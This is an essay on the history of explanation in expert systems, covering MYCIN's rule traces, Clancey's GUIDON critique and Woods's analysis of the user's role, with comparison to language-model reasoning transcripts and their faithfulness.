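# Do the reasoning transcripts of language models repeat the failure of rule-trace explanations?

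## MYCIN's rule traces and their modern counterpart

In the 1970s a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a computer program that advised physicians on serious bacterial infections. A physician who doubted one of its questions or conclusions could ask for the reasoning, and the program would print the rules it had applied. By the end of the decade William Clancey, a member of the group, was arguing that these printouts left out the strategy behind the steps and the reasons for believing the rules. His argument matters again because assistants that run on language models now show users a similar-looking step-by-step text that comes before the answer and seems to explain it. Whether this text repeats the old failure depends on what it does for the people who read it.

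### Rules and certainty factors

MYCIN was an early expert system. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects the project's papers. Its opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, defines an expert system as an AI program that offers expert-level solutions to complex problems, is understandable to people, and takes in new knowledge easily. Such a program keeps its subject knowledge (the knowledge base) separate from the machinery that draws conclusions (the inference engine).

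MYCIN's knowledge base consisted mostly of if-then rules supplied by specialists in infectious disease. Each rule had a premise, which listed conditions, and an action, which was the conclusion to draw when those conditions held. Under Rule 009, for example, if an organism is gram-negative (one of two groups into which a staining test sorts most bacteria) and a coccus (round), there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is *Neisseria*. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Edward Shortliffe, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on MYCIN, counted 200 rules in 1975. By 1978 there were almost 500.

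Medical rules have exceptions, so each one carries a certainty factor between −1 and +1, such as the .8 attached to Rule 009. A hypothesis counts as proved at +1 and disproved at −1, while 0 means that there is no evidence or that the evidence balances. Every fact about the patient carries such a number too. In one of Shortliffe's examples, a rule with a factor of .8 has three conditions, on stain, shape and oxygen use, and the facts behind them stand at 1.0, .8 and .6. The premise takes the lowest of these values, so the conclusion gets .6 × .8 = .48. When another rule supports the same conclusion with strength Y, the program replaces the old value X with X + Y(1 − X). A second rule contributing .5 would raise .48 to .74. More supporting evidence brings the total closer to 1 but never past it. The program treats a value of .2 or less as no knowledge, a threshold its builders chose by trial.

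These numbers are not probabilities, although they look like them. Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, interprets a certainty factor as a change in belief and shows how to convert it to a likelihood ratio, λ, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For evidence in favour, the certainty factor equals (λ − 1)/λ. A factor of .8 therefore means that the evidence is five times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false (λ = 5). Such evidence should raise a physician's estimate of the chance of some organism from 10 percent to about 36 percent. A physician who read ".8" as an 80 percent chance would be badly wrong, and nothing in the printed rule would correct the mistake. Shortliffe saw some of this danger. Physicians could qualify their own answers with whole numbers from −10 to 10, a scale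 chosen partly to discourage them from thinking of probabilities.

The combining formula also counts reports as separate evidence even when they share a source. Heckerman illustrates this weakness with the Chernobyl disaster. In his example, radio, television and newspapers all report thousands of deaths, but all three reports may come from one source.

### From a goal to a question

A program can run a set of rules in two directions. Forward chaining starts from the known facts and draws whatever conclusions follow. Backward chaining, which MYCIN mostly used, starts from a goal and works towards the facts it needs. Suppose the rules are "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", and the goal is to find out whether C is true. The program finds the rule that concludes C, which requires B. It then finds the rule that concludes B, which requires A, and asks the user whether A is true.

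MYCIN runs a whole consultation by trying to apply one rule, number 092, which Shortliffe calls the goal rule. Roughly, the rule is that if some organism requires treatment, the program should list the drugs that might work and pick the best. To find out whether an organism requires treatment, the program uses rule 090, under which it does if there is significant disease associated with it. Several other rules help determine significance. Under rule 038, for example, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. No rule infers where a culture came from, so the program asks the physician.

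Two procedures, MONITOR and FINDOUT, did this work by calling each other. MONITOR checked a rule's conditions one by one. Whenever it lacked a value, it called FINDOUT, which collected the rules that could supply the value and sent them back to MONITOR, or else asked the physician. For laboratory results, FINDOUT asked the physician first and tried the rules only if the physician did not know.

This design made explanation easy. The program asked nearly every question because a rule required the answer, so it could explain a question by displaying the rule. The order of the questions meant less than a physician might suppose, because it depended on the arbitrary order of rules on internal lists. Shortliffe reports that physicians were annoyed when the basic questions did not come first, so the builders made the program ask a standard set first.

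### WHY and HOW

The rules were stored as code in LISP, then the usual language for AI research. The first condition of rule 009 reads (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG), where CNTXT stands for the organism under discussion. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how the program turned such code into English. All the rules drew on a library of only 60 basic functions, each with a template, or phrase with blanks. Attributes such as the gram stain also had stored phrases. The program filled the blanks and printed a sentence to the effect that the gram stain of the organism is "gramneg".

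The certainty factor determined the wording of the conclusion. A factor of 1 made the conclusion "definite", .8 or more gave "strongly suggestive evidence", .4 up to .8 gave "suggestive evidence", and anything below .4 gave "weakly suggestive evidence". Nobody had to write an explanation for any particular rule. When an expert built a new rule from the standard parts, the program could display it in English at once. The English had exactly the same content as the LISP, so it left out anything the expert knew but had not put into the rule.

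During a consultation the program also kept a record that Scott and colleagues call the history tree. Each node represented a goal and recorded what the program asked the physician in pursuing it, which rules it tried, which succeeded and why the others failed. When a rule needed a fact that the program had not yet looked for, finding that fact became a new goal one level down. The WHY command moved up the tree towards the goal above, and HOW moved down towards the evidence.

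One published exchange shows both. An organism has grown from a patient's blood. Question 15 is whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY instead of answering. The program first restates the query in full, because "why" alone could mean several things. Then it prints the goal one level up, which is to determine the organism's category, and rule 037 under it. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning that it grows with or without oxygen. The fourth, that the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital, is still open. If it also holds, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, the family of *E. coli*, and weak evidence (.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

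The physician types WHY again, and MYCIN displays rule 003, which uses the category to help determine the organism's identity. The program has already established that the blood culture came from a sterile source. If the organism also shares certain properties with one or more members of its category, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.9) for each of those members.

The physician then types HOW and a line number from the printout to ask for the basis of that line. For HOW 1.3, which concerns the conclusion that the organism is facultative, the reply cites rule 027, which gave .8 to "facultative" and .2 to "anaerobic", the label for organisms that grow without oxygen. For HOW 1.1, which concerns the gram stain, the reply is that the physician supplied that fact in answer to question 11.

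A printout of this kind, a list of if-then rules offered as the explanation, is a rule trace. This one repays a little arithmetic. Suppose the physician answers that the infection did not come from the hospital, and suppose stain and shape are certain. The weakest condition of rule 037 is then the facultative one, at .8, and the conclusion about the family enters the record at .8 × .8 = .64. The rule trace shows .8, which is what the rule would be worth on perfect evidence. A determined user could work out the lower figure by typing HOW for each condition, provided they also knew to multiply. A variant of the exchange appears in *Explanation* (1980), a chapter about TEIRESIAS, the program in which Randall Davis developed these facilities. There a second rule counts .2 against "facultative", and the printout gives a total of .6 without saying how it got there. (The formula that Heckerman gives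 for mixed evidence would make it .75.)

HOW could also describe steps the program had not yet taken. In another example in *Explanation*, the reply names one rule in use, one that has already succeeded, and one that the program will try later. After MYCIN had given its advice, physicians could type questions in ordinary English, including questions about things that had not happened. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN replied that only rule 033 could have led to that identification, and that the rule required a round organism, while this one was a rod. The question-answering method was crude. Scott and colleagues describe a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 sentence patterns, which was enough for a field with a small technical vocabulary.

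MYCIN showed its reasoning in pieces, on request. This kept physicians from being shown too many rules at once, but anyone who wanted to see the whole line of reasoning had to ask for it step by step. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) acknowledged this drawback in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*.

### A debugging command for physicians

The facility began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter in the 1984 book, Shortliffe added a command named RULE that displayed, in LISP, the rule the program was considering. At the weekly meetings, the group saw that an English version would give the user a "partial justification" of the question, and so might be useful to a physician. They built the translator, and when the first journal article on MYCIN appeared in 1973, a translated rule was the only explanation the program could offer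 during a consultation. Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added the history tree and HOW.

*Explanation* gives the motives in a different order. It starts from the worry that users would be unlikely to accept a "black box" that printed only its final answers, and presents debugging as a further use. The two accounts can both be true if the aim of explaining and the display used to do it had separate origins. The group's first grant application, in October 1973, already promised a program that could explain its knowledge and justify its recommendations. In the same year G. Anthony Gorry, who had worked on a kidney-disease program at MIT, argued in print that experts would need to see the steps and facts behind a program's deductions, and his argument influenced the Stanford group. According to the retrospective chapter, nobody could recall exactly when the idea first came up. When the group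 wanted an explanation for physicians, it had available a display that its programmers had been using.

That origin shaped the design. *Explanation* ranks accuracy first among its goals, followed by comprehensibility and then convenience, because a debugging tool is useless if it makes the program look better than it is. Davis writes of resisting the temptation to dress things up a bit and cover over the less impressive parts of MYCIN's behaviour. When the goals conflicted, the physician got the accurate version. For instance, the first eight or nine questions of a consultation came from start-up routines that did not follow the normal chaining, so a physician who typed WHY at that stage could see perplexing operations that made sense only to a programmer.

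The approach assumed that a replay of what the program did can serve as an explanation if it has the right level of detail. The chapter states this assumption openly and calls it perhaps the greatest limitation of the approach. The assumption was appealing because the rules came from physicians, so a replay of them ought to make sense to physicians. But a programmer looking for an error needs to know which rule fired, whereas a physician has to decide whether to give the patient the drug. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* points out that physicians bear moral and legal responsibility for that decision. When the group later surveyed 200 physicians, good explanations were the most important requirement for a program of this kind, but the survey could not establish that a replay of rules would meet that requirement.

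### How much of the chain to show

Typing WHY five times to climb five levels is tedious, and some levels tell the user little. One of MYCIN's rules, for example, concludes that a gram-positive, rod-shaped organism is a gram-positive rod. To skip such steps, Davis needed a measure of how informative each one was. He borrowed loosely from information theory, where an improbable message carries more information than an expected one, and defined the information in a rule as −(log CF), the negative logarithm of its certainty factor. A rule that is true by definition has a certainty factor of 1 and scores zero, while weaker rules score higher.

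The program added up the scores along the chain from the current question to the top goal and rescaled the total to 10. A number after WHY then set the size of the jump. Because of the rescaling it makes no difference which base the logarithm has. Take an invented chain in which rules 037 and 003 come first, followed by a definition and then a rule of middling strength:

| Step upward from the question | Certainty factor | −ln CF | Distance out of 10 |
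|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 037 | .8 | .223 | 2.2 |
| Rule 003 | .9 | .105 | 1.0 |
| A definition | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A rule of middling strength | .5 | .693 | 6.8 |

The scores add up to 1.02. WHY 3 would cover roughly the first three steps in one sentence, and the last step alone would account for most of the remaining distance. In the published example, a physician types WHY 4 when the program asks whether a significant number of organisms grew in the culture. Three rules lie on the way up, with factors of .9, 1.0 and .9. The program skips the intermediate steps and replies only that the answer will help decide which organisms the treatment should cover. If that was too terse, the physician could use the EXPLAIN command to see the omitted steps.

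The measure suits a reader who wants to know where the doubt enters, since the weakest rules take up the most room. It suits a beginner much less well, because a definition that a student has never met scores zero, and two rules with the same certainty factor score the same even if the reader knows one of them by heart. *Explanation* concedes this, and also concedes that certainty factors are not probabilities, so their logarithm has no formal basis. It defends the number only as a setting that the user can raise or lower. Wallis and Shortliffe report that the feature was "seldom used" because users had to add the number themselves, and they remark that it would be better if the program could detect on its own when a summary was appropriate.

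### The modern counterpart

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and, unlike MYCIN, has no list of rules to print. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, then selects one and appends it. The text it writes between the question and the answer is its chain of thought, and a reasoning model is a language model that has learned in training to write a long one. Since every token depends on the tokens before it, the chain of thought can change the answer, as MYCIN's intermediate conclusions could.

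Some assistants show the user the chain of thought, which is then called a reasoning transcript. Others show a shorter rewriting of it, called a transcript summary. In many products the user sees neither until they open a panel or click a line, which is about the closest modern equivalent to typing WHY in MYCIN. But the click usually brings up the whole text, whereas WHY brought up one rule and HOW brought up the grounds for one condition.

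The deeper difference is that MYCIN showed the physician the same rule it had run, so a rule trace could be incomplete or baffling and still be right about which rule had fired. A language model's transcript gives no such assurance. The computation happens in the model's learned numerical parameters, and a sentence such as "the dose is too high for a child" may or may not describe what determined the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the answer. MYCIN's traces were quite faithful by construction, at least for the parts of its work that were in rules, but researchers have to measure the faithfulness of a language model's transcripts. Both kinds of program also carry a risk of overreliance, which means accepting a machine's answer when it is wrong. An orderly series of steps, faithful or not, can make a wrong answer easier to accept.

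## What the rule traces left out, 1979 to 1983

The case against MYCIN's rule traces grew out of an attempt to teach with them. Clancey built a tutoring program, GUIDON, which was running by early 1979, to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. The rules seemed suitable because they came from physicians, the program's advice had done well in formal evaluations, and MYCIN could already print them in English. Clancey expected the engineering to be straightforward, but *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey 1982) reports that it was "completely surprising" how little MYCIN's explanation facility could do for a student. The paper, which appeared in a journal in 1983, describes what was missing.

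### Teaching from the rules

In a GUIDON session, the student and the program discussed one patient, with the student playing the consultant by asking for data and proposing causes. MYCIN had already solved the case, so GUIDON could compare the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's, rule by rule. A separate set of about 200 tutoring rules determined when GUIDON would hint, quiz, correct or not intervene.

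In *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, Clancey reproduces a session in which GUIDON tutors a student on a burned patient with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The student names three organisms. GUIDON accepts the pneumococcus because of the patient's age and *Pseudomonas* because of the burn, and cites the rule behind each. It agrees that age also points to the third organism, *Neisseria*, but asks whether two other facts support that conclusion. The student says they do not, and GUIDON confirms that these facts are good reason to rule *Neisseria* out.

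Students could in principle have skipped all this and questioned MYCIN directly by typing WHY and HOW. Clancey thought this would be an inefficient way to learn, since MYCIN showed its reasoning only piece by piece. It also kept no model of the user, so a first-year student and a professor got the same printout. GUIDON kept a model that used each rule's difficulty and the student's year of training and earlier answers to estimate which rules the student already knew.

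However, a model of the student could not make up for gaps in the rules. In *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, Clancey (1986) describes the exchange that changed his mind about the rules. The patient is 34. The student suggests *Neisseria*, GUIDON prompts for the supporting facts, and the student types AGE. GUIDON replies that the patient's age is not evidence for that conclusion. Yet MYCIN had a rule that treated an age between 15 and 55 as evidence for *Neisseria*, the same rule GUIDON cited in the session about the burned patient.

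MYCIN had already evaluated the rule's other conditions for the burned patient, such as whether the meningitis was bacterial, but some were still open for the second patient. MYCIN had therefore drawn no conclusion about the second patient, and GUIDON treated that as a lack of evidence. The student had probably thought of *Neisseria*, as physicians do, on hearing the patient's age and a few early signs of meningitis.

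GUIDON could not identify age as the point of the rule, because all the conditions in a rule had the same form. In rule 535, those conditions serve different purposes. There are five: the infection is meningitis, the evidence so far is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. If all five hold, there is some evidence for the pneumococcus (.3) or *E. coli* (.2). The first three conditions establish the context. The fourth is a screening condition that keeps the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. Only the fifth is evidence. When Clancey removed the context and screening conditions from MYCIN's rules, the vast majority had one condition left. A physician who read rule 535 in a rule trace saw five conditions joined by "and", with no indication that the first four served other purposes.

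### What surrounds the steroids rule

Clancey's main example is rule 543, which he calls the steroids rule. It applies when the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the infection is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids (drugs that suppress the immune system). Its conclusion is that the cause may be *E. coli* (.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (.1).

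In a consultation that Clancey prints, this rule prompts question 23, whether J. Smith is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The physician types WHY three times. The first reply is rule 343: if the patient is not a compromised host, he is definitely not immunosuppressed. The second is rule 395: if he is not immunosuppressed, he has definitely not received corticosteroids. The third is the steroids rule itself.

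Every line is correct, but the trace is a poor explanation. Steroids suppress the immune system, which leaves the patient open to infection. The trace runs the other way, from the absence of an effect to the absence of its cause, because that order lets the program ask one fewer question. Readers need to know already what steroids do to reverse the chain, since its only link between steroids and *E. coli* is the assertion that one is evidence for the other.

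Clancey drew a diagram of what a teacher would want to add. The rule appears near the bottom, shortened to "if steroids, then gram-negative rods" because all three organisms belong to that class. He surrounded it with three kinds of knowledge that MYCIN lacked.

Strategy is the plan that puts goals and hypotheses in order. Here the plan is to establish the range of possible diagnoses early by asking about things that would widen it. A question about the patient's defences does this because a weakened patient can fall ill from organisms that would not harm a healthy one.

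Clancey uses "structure" to mean the categories that connect a general plan to the particular facts it needs. One hierarchy in the diagram runs from infection through meningitis and acute meningitis to bacterial meningitis and its unusual causes. Another lists steroids under current medications, and current medications under the factors that can compromise a host. A general statement links the two hierarchies: in bacterial meningitis, the risk factors of a compromised host suggest unusual organisms.

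The bottom level is support, Clancey's word for a rule's justification. Here the justification is that steroids impair the immune response, which makes the patient susceptible to enterobacteriaceae, bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body.

MYCIN had little structural knowledge. Its knowledge base did not record that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the edited reprint of the paper, describes the rules as "links without labels". A rule could connect a complete blood count with a white-cell count, for instance, but the rule language could not express that the second is part of the first. Some words in the rules had also broadened in meaning. "Significance" had come to cover both evidence of infection and freedom from contamination. This did no harm to the program's conclusions, but a reader of the trace had to guess which was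 meant.

### The plan hidden in the order of clauses

Physicians had complained about the order of MYCIN's questions, and the builders had responded by giving the opening ones a fixed order. Clancey traced the order of the remaining questions to two sources, which a user could not tell apart.

One was the arbitrary order of the rules, which reflected only when someone had entered each one. MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids because rule 535 stood ahead of rule 543. The effect is plain in a stretch of one consultation, which Clancey sorted by the organism that each question bore on:

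| Question | Subject | Organism in view |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Past neurosurgery | *E. coli* |
| 33 | Crowded living conditions | *Neisseria* |
| 34 | Recent alcoholism | Pneumococcus |
| 35 | Infection acquired in hospital | *Haemophilus influenzae* |
| 36 | Epiglottitis (a throat infection) | *Haemophilus influenzae* |
| 37 | Otitis media (a middle-ear infection) | *Haemophilus influenzae* |
| 38 | Removal of the spleen | Pneumococcus |
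| 39 | Burns | *Pseudomonas* |

The program considers the pneumococcus, leaves it for three questions and then returns to it. A physician would have a reason for doing this, but MYCIN's questions came in that sequence only because of list order. An accurate answer to "why this question now?" would have cited that order.

The other source was the order of conditions within a rule, and here the rule authors did have a reason for their choice. In logic, the order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference, but MYCIN settled each condition before moving to the next, so the order worked as a set of instructions. Because the steroids rule lists "the infection is meningitis" before "the infection is bacterial", the program settled them in that order. It could not explain why, because the rule did not include the author's reason.

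Clancey recovered the plan by drawing MYCIN's goals as a tree and listing them in the order in which the program settled them. It first determined whether there was an infection, and then whether it was in the blood, the bladder or the meninges. Next it determined which cultures were contaminated, which showed significant growth, and what had grown in them. Then, for organisms that no culture had shown, it determined whether the infection was meningitis, whether it was bacterial, and which bacteria the treatment should cover. Both halves move from the general to the specific. The plan is sensible, though a physician's would be more flexible, and a student could have used it. But it existed only as a pattern repeated across rules, forty of which opened with the same three conditions, so no single rule trace could reveal it.

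The group did have one way to represent strategy. Davis had introduced meta-rules, which set the order in which to try other rules. For pelvic abscesses, one meta-rule put rules mentioning the enterobacteriaceae ahead of rules mentioning gram-positive rods. Printing it would have shown a physician this order. But it left out the principle of considering common causes before rare ones, and the fact that the enterobacteriaceae are the more common cause of pelvic infections. In Clancey's view, a strategy in this form can be taught by examples but cannot be explained.

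Clancey had a good idea of what a strategic explanation sounds like because he had recorded a teacher giving them. The teacher, Tim Beckett, was a physician known at Stanford for his teaching. In an exchange that Clancey quotes, Beckett interrupts a student who is examining a patient and advises him to "ask a couple of general questions maybe that could lead you into other areas", instead of zeroing in. The advice contains no medical terms, so a student could use it with the next patient. As a repair, Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* (1981) presented the program NEOMYCIN, which kept this kind of strategy separate from the medical facts.

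### The tetracycline rule

Strategy concerns why a step comes when it does. A separate question, whether the step is right, had bothered Clancey since his first months on the project. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he wrote an essay in April 1975 asking why one very simple rule was so difficult to understand. The rule was that patients under 8 should not get the antibiotic tetracycline. (His later accounts give the age as 7.) He knew what all the words meant, but he could not see why the rule was correct.

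The reason is a chain of events that appears nowhere in the rule. Clancey writes it out with three intermediate steps:

1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug binds to the growing bones, a process called chelation.
3. The teeth become discoloured.
4. This is an undesirable change in the body.
5. Therefore the physician should not give the drug.

A physician who knows the chain behind the rule can tell when to break it. An infection might kill the patient and blackened teeth will not, so prescribing tetracycline may be right if it is the only drug available. "You can deliberately break the rule because you understand it," Clancey writes. Someone who has only the rule must either obey it or ignore it blindly. A rule trace therefore does not help users, who must judge the machine's advice, recognise a case where a sound rule does not apply.

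His other example is an outbreak of *Coccidioides* meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught the disease by travelling to California's San Joaquin Valley, but these patients had not made the trip. Freak winds had carried the organisms to them. A program whose rules connect the disease with travel would miss these cases. A physician who knows that travel matters because it brings people into contact with the organism can see that wind might do the same.

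Clancey sorted the justifications of MYCIN's rules into four kinds. An identification rule classifies something by its properties, for example by treating a gram-negative, anaerobic rod as a sign of the genus *Bacteroides* (.6). A world fact rule draws on common knowledge, such as the fact that a male patient is not pregnant. A definition rule follows from what a term means. For example, a patient who swallowed a drug that the gut absorbs poorly did not receive it adequately, because "adequately" means that enough of it reached the body. A causal rule, such as the tetracycline rule, depends on a process that links its premise to its conclusion. Naming the kind is usually enough to explain a rule of the first three kinds, but a causal rule needs an argument.

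Medicine could only partly explain many of the causal rules. Clancey borrows a division into mere correlations, complications (where the direction of cause is known but the conditions are not) and well-understood mechanisms, and he places most of MYCIN's causal rules among the complications. The rules' certainty factors reflected both how strongly a symptom pointed to a cause and how important it was to bear that cause in mind when choosing a treatment. So the .4 for *E. coli* in the steroids rule may partly reflect the danger of leaving *E. coli* untreated. The English printout presented the number purely as strength of evidence, so a physician could misread it.

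For GUIDON, Clancey attached justifications to some of the rules by hand. The justification for rule 578, the burn rule, is a short paragraph: a fresh burn is sterile for a very brief time, gram-negative organisms dominate by the third day, and by the fifth they have invaded the tissue well below the surface. After it come a journal reference, the name of the physician responsible, and the date of the last change. A reader could check all of this, but it was stored text that MYCIN did not use in its reasoning.

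### How much detail is enough

Clancey saw that there is no natural place to stop when adding what a rule trace left out. The tetracycline chain has three intermediate steps because he chose to write three. Each can be broken into smaller steps, such as how the drug binds to bone, which ions take part, and under what conditions. Before long the explanation is about the theory of chemical bonds, which no physician wants at the bedside.

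Even so, most readers stop asking why once they learn that tetracycline discolours teeth. Clancey argues that an explanation satisfies people when it connects to a concept they already have. Almost all of MYCIN's reasons for withholding an antibiotic are undesirable changes in the body, such as nausea, diarrhoea or sensitivity to light. Anyone who has seen a few of these will recognise discoloured teeth as another, and will not ask why people dislike having black teeth. Clancey calls these stopping points "islands of familiarity".

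A good explanation of a rule may have to become more general instead of adding detail, because the concept people already know is often more general than the rule. One of MYCIN's rules connects a white-cell count below 2.5 with *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas* and *Klebsiella*. Clancey's expansion of it generalizes from the count to a shortage of white cells, then to a suppressed immune system, and then to a compromised host, whom organisms already living in the body can infect. It then narrows to gram-negative rods and finally to the three organisms. The most general part is the useful one, because most people already picture infection as a fight between the body and invaders.

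Rule 500 is a clearer example. It converts the protein level of the spinal fluid into degrees of belief about four types of meningitis, across five ranges, with 18 certainty factors in all. Printed in full, the rule is close to unreadable, and it conveys less than the expert's explanations even though it holds more information. The expert said that a protein level below 40 makes him think of viral infection, and one above 100 of bacterial or fungal infection or tuberculosis. When pressed, he said that a low value suggests an acute process and a high value suggests a severe or long-lasting one. The most general explanation is that infection of the meninges stimulates the production of protein.

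What counts as familiar depends on the listener, so an explanation produced without a model of the user can leave out facts the user needs. Clancey wrote a small program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a standard story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient a compromised host. This is far better than a list of five conditions, but it works only for someone who knows that the pneumococcus normally lives in the throat and can pass from the lungs to the meninges through the blood.

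A satisfying explanation can also be false. Medical students long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but Clancey keeps it as a memory aid. That is reasonable for students, though a satisfying but false explanation could mislead a physician who is deciding whether to trust a piece of advice.

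### Accurate records, missing reasons

MYCIN's rule traces were incomplete but still faithful, since rules 343, 395 and 543 had led it to ask about J. Smith. The exchange about the 34-year-old patient shows that an omission can lead to a false statement when a program relies on incomplete rules. In that exchange, however, the false statement came from GUIDON, which had to judge a student using rules that did not mark which of their parts were evidence.

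More careful tracing would therefore not have helped. The strategy was partly implicit in the arrangement of conditions and partly did not exist. The justifications had never been in the program, and often the experts were not thinking of them either. Clancey found that physicians who believed and followed a rule very often could not explain why it was correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they could hardly have consciously reasoned that way when using the rule. An expert deciding whether to give a child tetracycline does not think through the drug's chemistry, because it is the same for every child.

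Clancey considered writing the causal steps into the rules, so that a trace would display them, but thought this would make the program worse at diagnosis. Most of the steps in an infection cannot be observed. A physician usually works out how the organism got in after deciding which organism it is, and uses the causal story to check that everything fits. Clancey writes that causal principles are good for summarising an argument, but "they don't drive the process of medical reasoning".

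A justification of the kind Clancey wanted explains why a rule is sound, but it does not report what produced the answer. MYCIN withheld tetracycline from a child because a rule fired. Chelation, which justifies the rule, played no part in the program's reasoning. A user may well need both the justification and a faithful account of what the program did.

It is harder to tell how much users would have gained from the missing knowledge. Clancey's evidence came from closely reading several hundred rules, interviewing at length the physicians who wrote them, and building GUIDON. That is ample to show what the traces left out, but his paper reports no trial in which physicians or students judged advice with and without strategy or justification. It also argues mostly from the needs of a student, who has to solve the next case alone, whereas a physician consulting MYCIN only has to decide about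 the current one. Clancey believed that most of the problems carry over to any inexperienced user. The tetracycline example makes a good case for justification, but the case for strategy is weaker, since a physician can often weigh a recommendation without knowing why MYCIN asked its questions in that order.

Clancey ends his paper with the design's merits. Uniform rules were easy to write, and they let the group build and test a working program when little was known about how people reason. To record the purpose of every condition, a busy specialist would have had to become, in Clancey's phrase, a "taxonomist of his own knowledge".

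### Clancey's second thoughts

In his 1993 notes, ten years after the journal article, Clancey wrote that the division into strategy, structure and support "holds up", but his view of support had changed. He had once thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He now preferred to call it a design rationale, an account people give afterwards of why they adopted a rule and what was wrong with the one before it. People can give any number of such accounts for or against a rule, depending on the circumstances in which someone applies it.

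The change matters for anyone who reads a justification to decide whether to believe a machine. On the older view, the chelation story proves the tetracycline rule, but on the later view it records what worried the rule's writers, and the reader still has to ask whether the same worry applies to this patient. The later view better fits Clancey's own example of breaking the rule. It also makes justifications less reassuring than they look, because people can find a fluent rationale for a bad rule as well as for a good one.

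Clancey is harsher about his old picture of the user. The group had assumed that knowledge passed from experts into the program, and from the program to people who lacked it. He compares the programmers to priests who write down the word from above and hand it on as commandments, leaving the user only to listen. He had therefore never discussed explanation as a negotiation, in which both sides work out what the problem is and how far the adviser's competence extends. He cites a study of radio phone-in shows in which callers negotiated with the expert in this way. If he could start again, he writes, he would give MYCIN to medical students and challenge them to defeat it by bringing cases from the clinic on which it failed and explaining why. They would learn some medicine, as well as when not to trust the program.

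Taken together, Clancey's work makes four separate charges against the rule trace, and an explanation could escape one of them while remaining open to the others:

- No strategy: it lists the steps without the plan that put them in that order, or any sign that there was no plan.
- No justification: it gives no grounds for believing that a step is correct, and so no way to recognise the case where it fails.
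- Wrong level of detail: it reproduces the grain of the program's own steps, which may be too fine to take in or too coarse to understand.
- No fit to the listener: it is the same for everyone, whatever the reader already knows or wants to find out.

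## The user as judge of the machine's answer, 1985 to 1987

All four charges concern the contents of an explanation. David Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), looked instead at the job that an expert system leaves for its user. Woods was a psychologist at Westinghouse who worked on control rooms for power plants. He and Erik Hollnagel had recently founded cognitive systems engineering, which studies people and machines as a single problem-solving system. On this view, the person and the machine should be judged by how well they do together, which may be worse than the machine would do alone.

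### A hypothetical consultant

Woods analysed an imaginary program designed above all to give answers that are usually correct. The user starts a session, and the program determines what data it needs, requests them, and offers a solution. The user may then ask for an explanation, if the program can give one, before accepting or overriding the solution.

Woods lets readers judge how far this describes the AI consultants of the day, but adds that developers had already built expert systems this way. MYCIN comes close to this description, since *Beyond Intelligent Interfaces* (1992) calls it a classical expert system, the kind that asks the user many questions and then returns an answer.

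In this arrangement, the user gathers data and filters out bad solutions. These jobs fall to the user because the designers automate only the reasoning, so someone still has to examine the patient beforehand and act on the answer afterwards. Interface design then means using the human "as an interface between the machine and its environment".

Designers knew that users often resisted such programs, but they tended to treat this as a separate problem. Langlotz and Shortliffe wrote in 1983 that excellent decisions do not guarantee acceptance, and one proposal was to bundle the advice with useful extras such as computerised forms and standard reports. In the same year Mulsant and Servan-Schreiber suggested letting physicians enter the facts they considered important, even if the program did not use them. Woods thought that resistance was very often a symptom of a bad division of work, such as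 the machine's control of the session. On that view, letting physicians enter unused facts would address the resistance but not its cause.

Filtering is also harder than it sounds, because the output is often a list of possible diagnoses with a number beside each. The user has to decide whether "the machine's solution" is the most likely diagnosis or the one that would be most dangerous to miss, and what to do when several score high or none does. Often the numbers justify only a ranking, but the display makes the differences between them look meaningful. Physicians who read MYCIN's certainty factors as probabilities risked a similar error.

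### Responsibility without authority

The user of the hypothetical consultant is responsible for the outcome and, in principle, has the authority to override the machine. Woods doubted that this authority was real. If users can only accept or reject the machine's answer, some will reject everything, perhaps after finding grounds to call the machine unreliable. Others will stop judging, because the consequences of overriding a machine that turns out to be right would be too serious for them. Woods calls this a double bind between responsibility and authority. It rarely arises with human specialists, since people who refer a case to a specialist usually hand over both.

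*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes how users in this bind are judged after something has gone wrong. They are blamed if they rejected a right answer or accepted a wrong one, and even if they rightly distrusted the answer but then failed to solve the problem themselves. Calling the output "advice", as designers may do, doesn't change this. The people who assign the blame know how the case ended, which the user didn't know when deciding.

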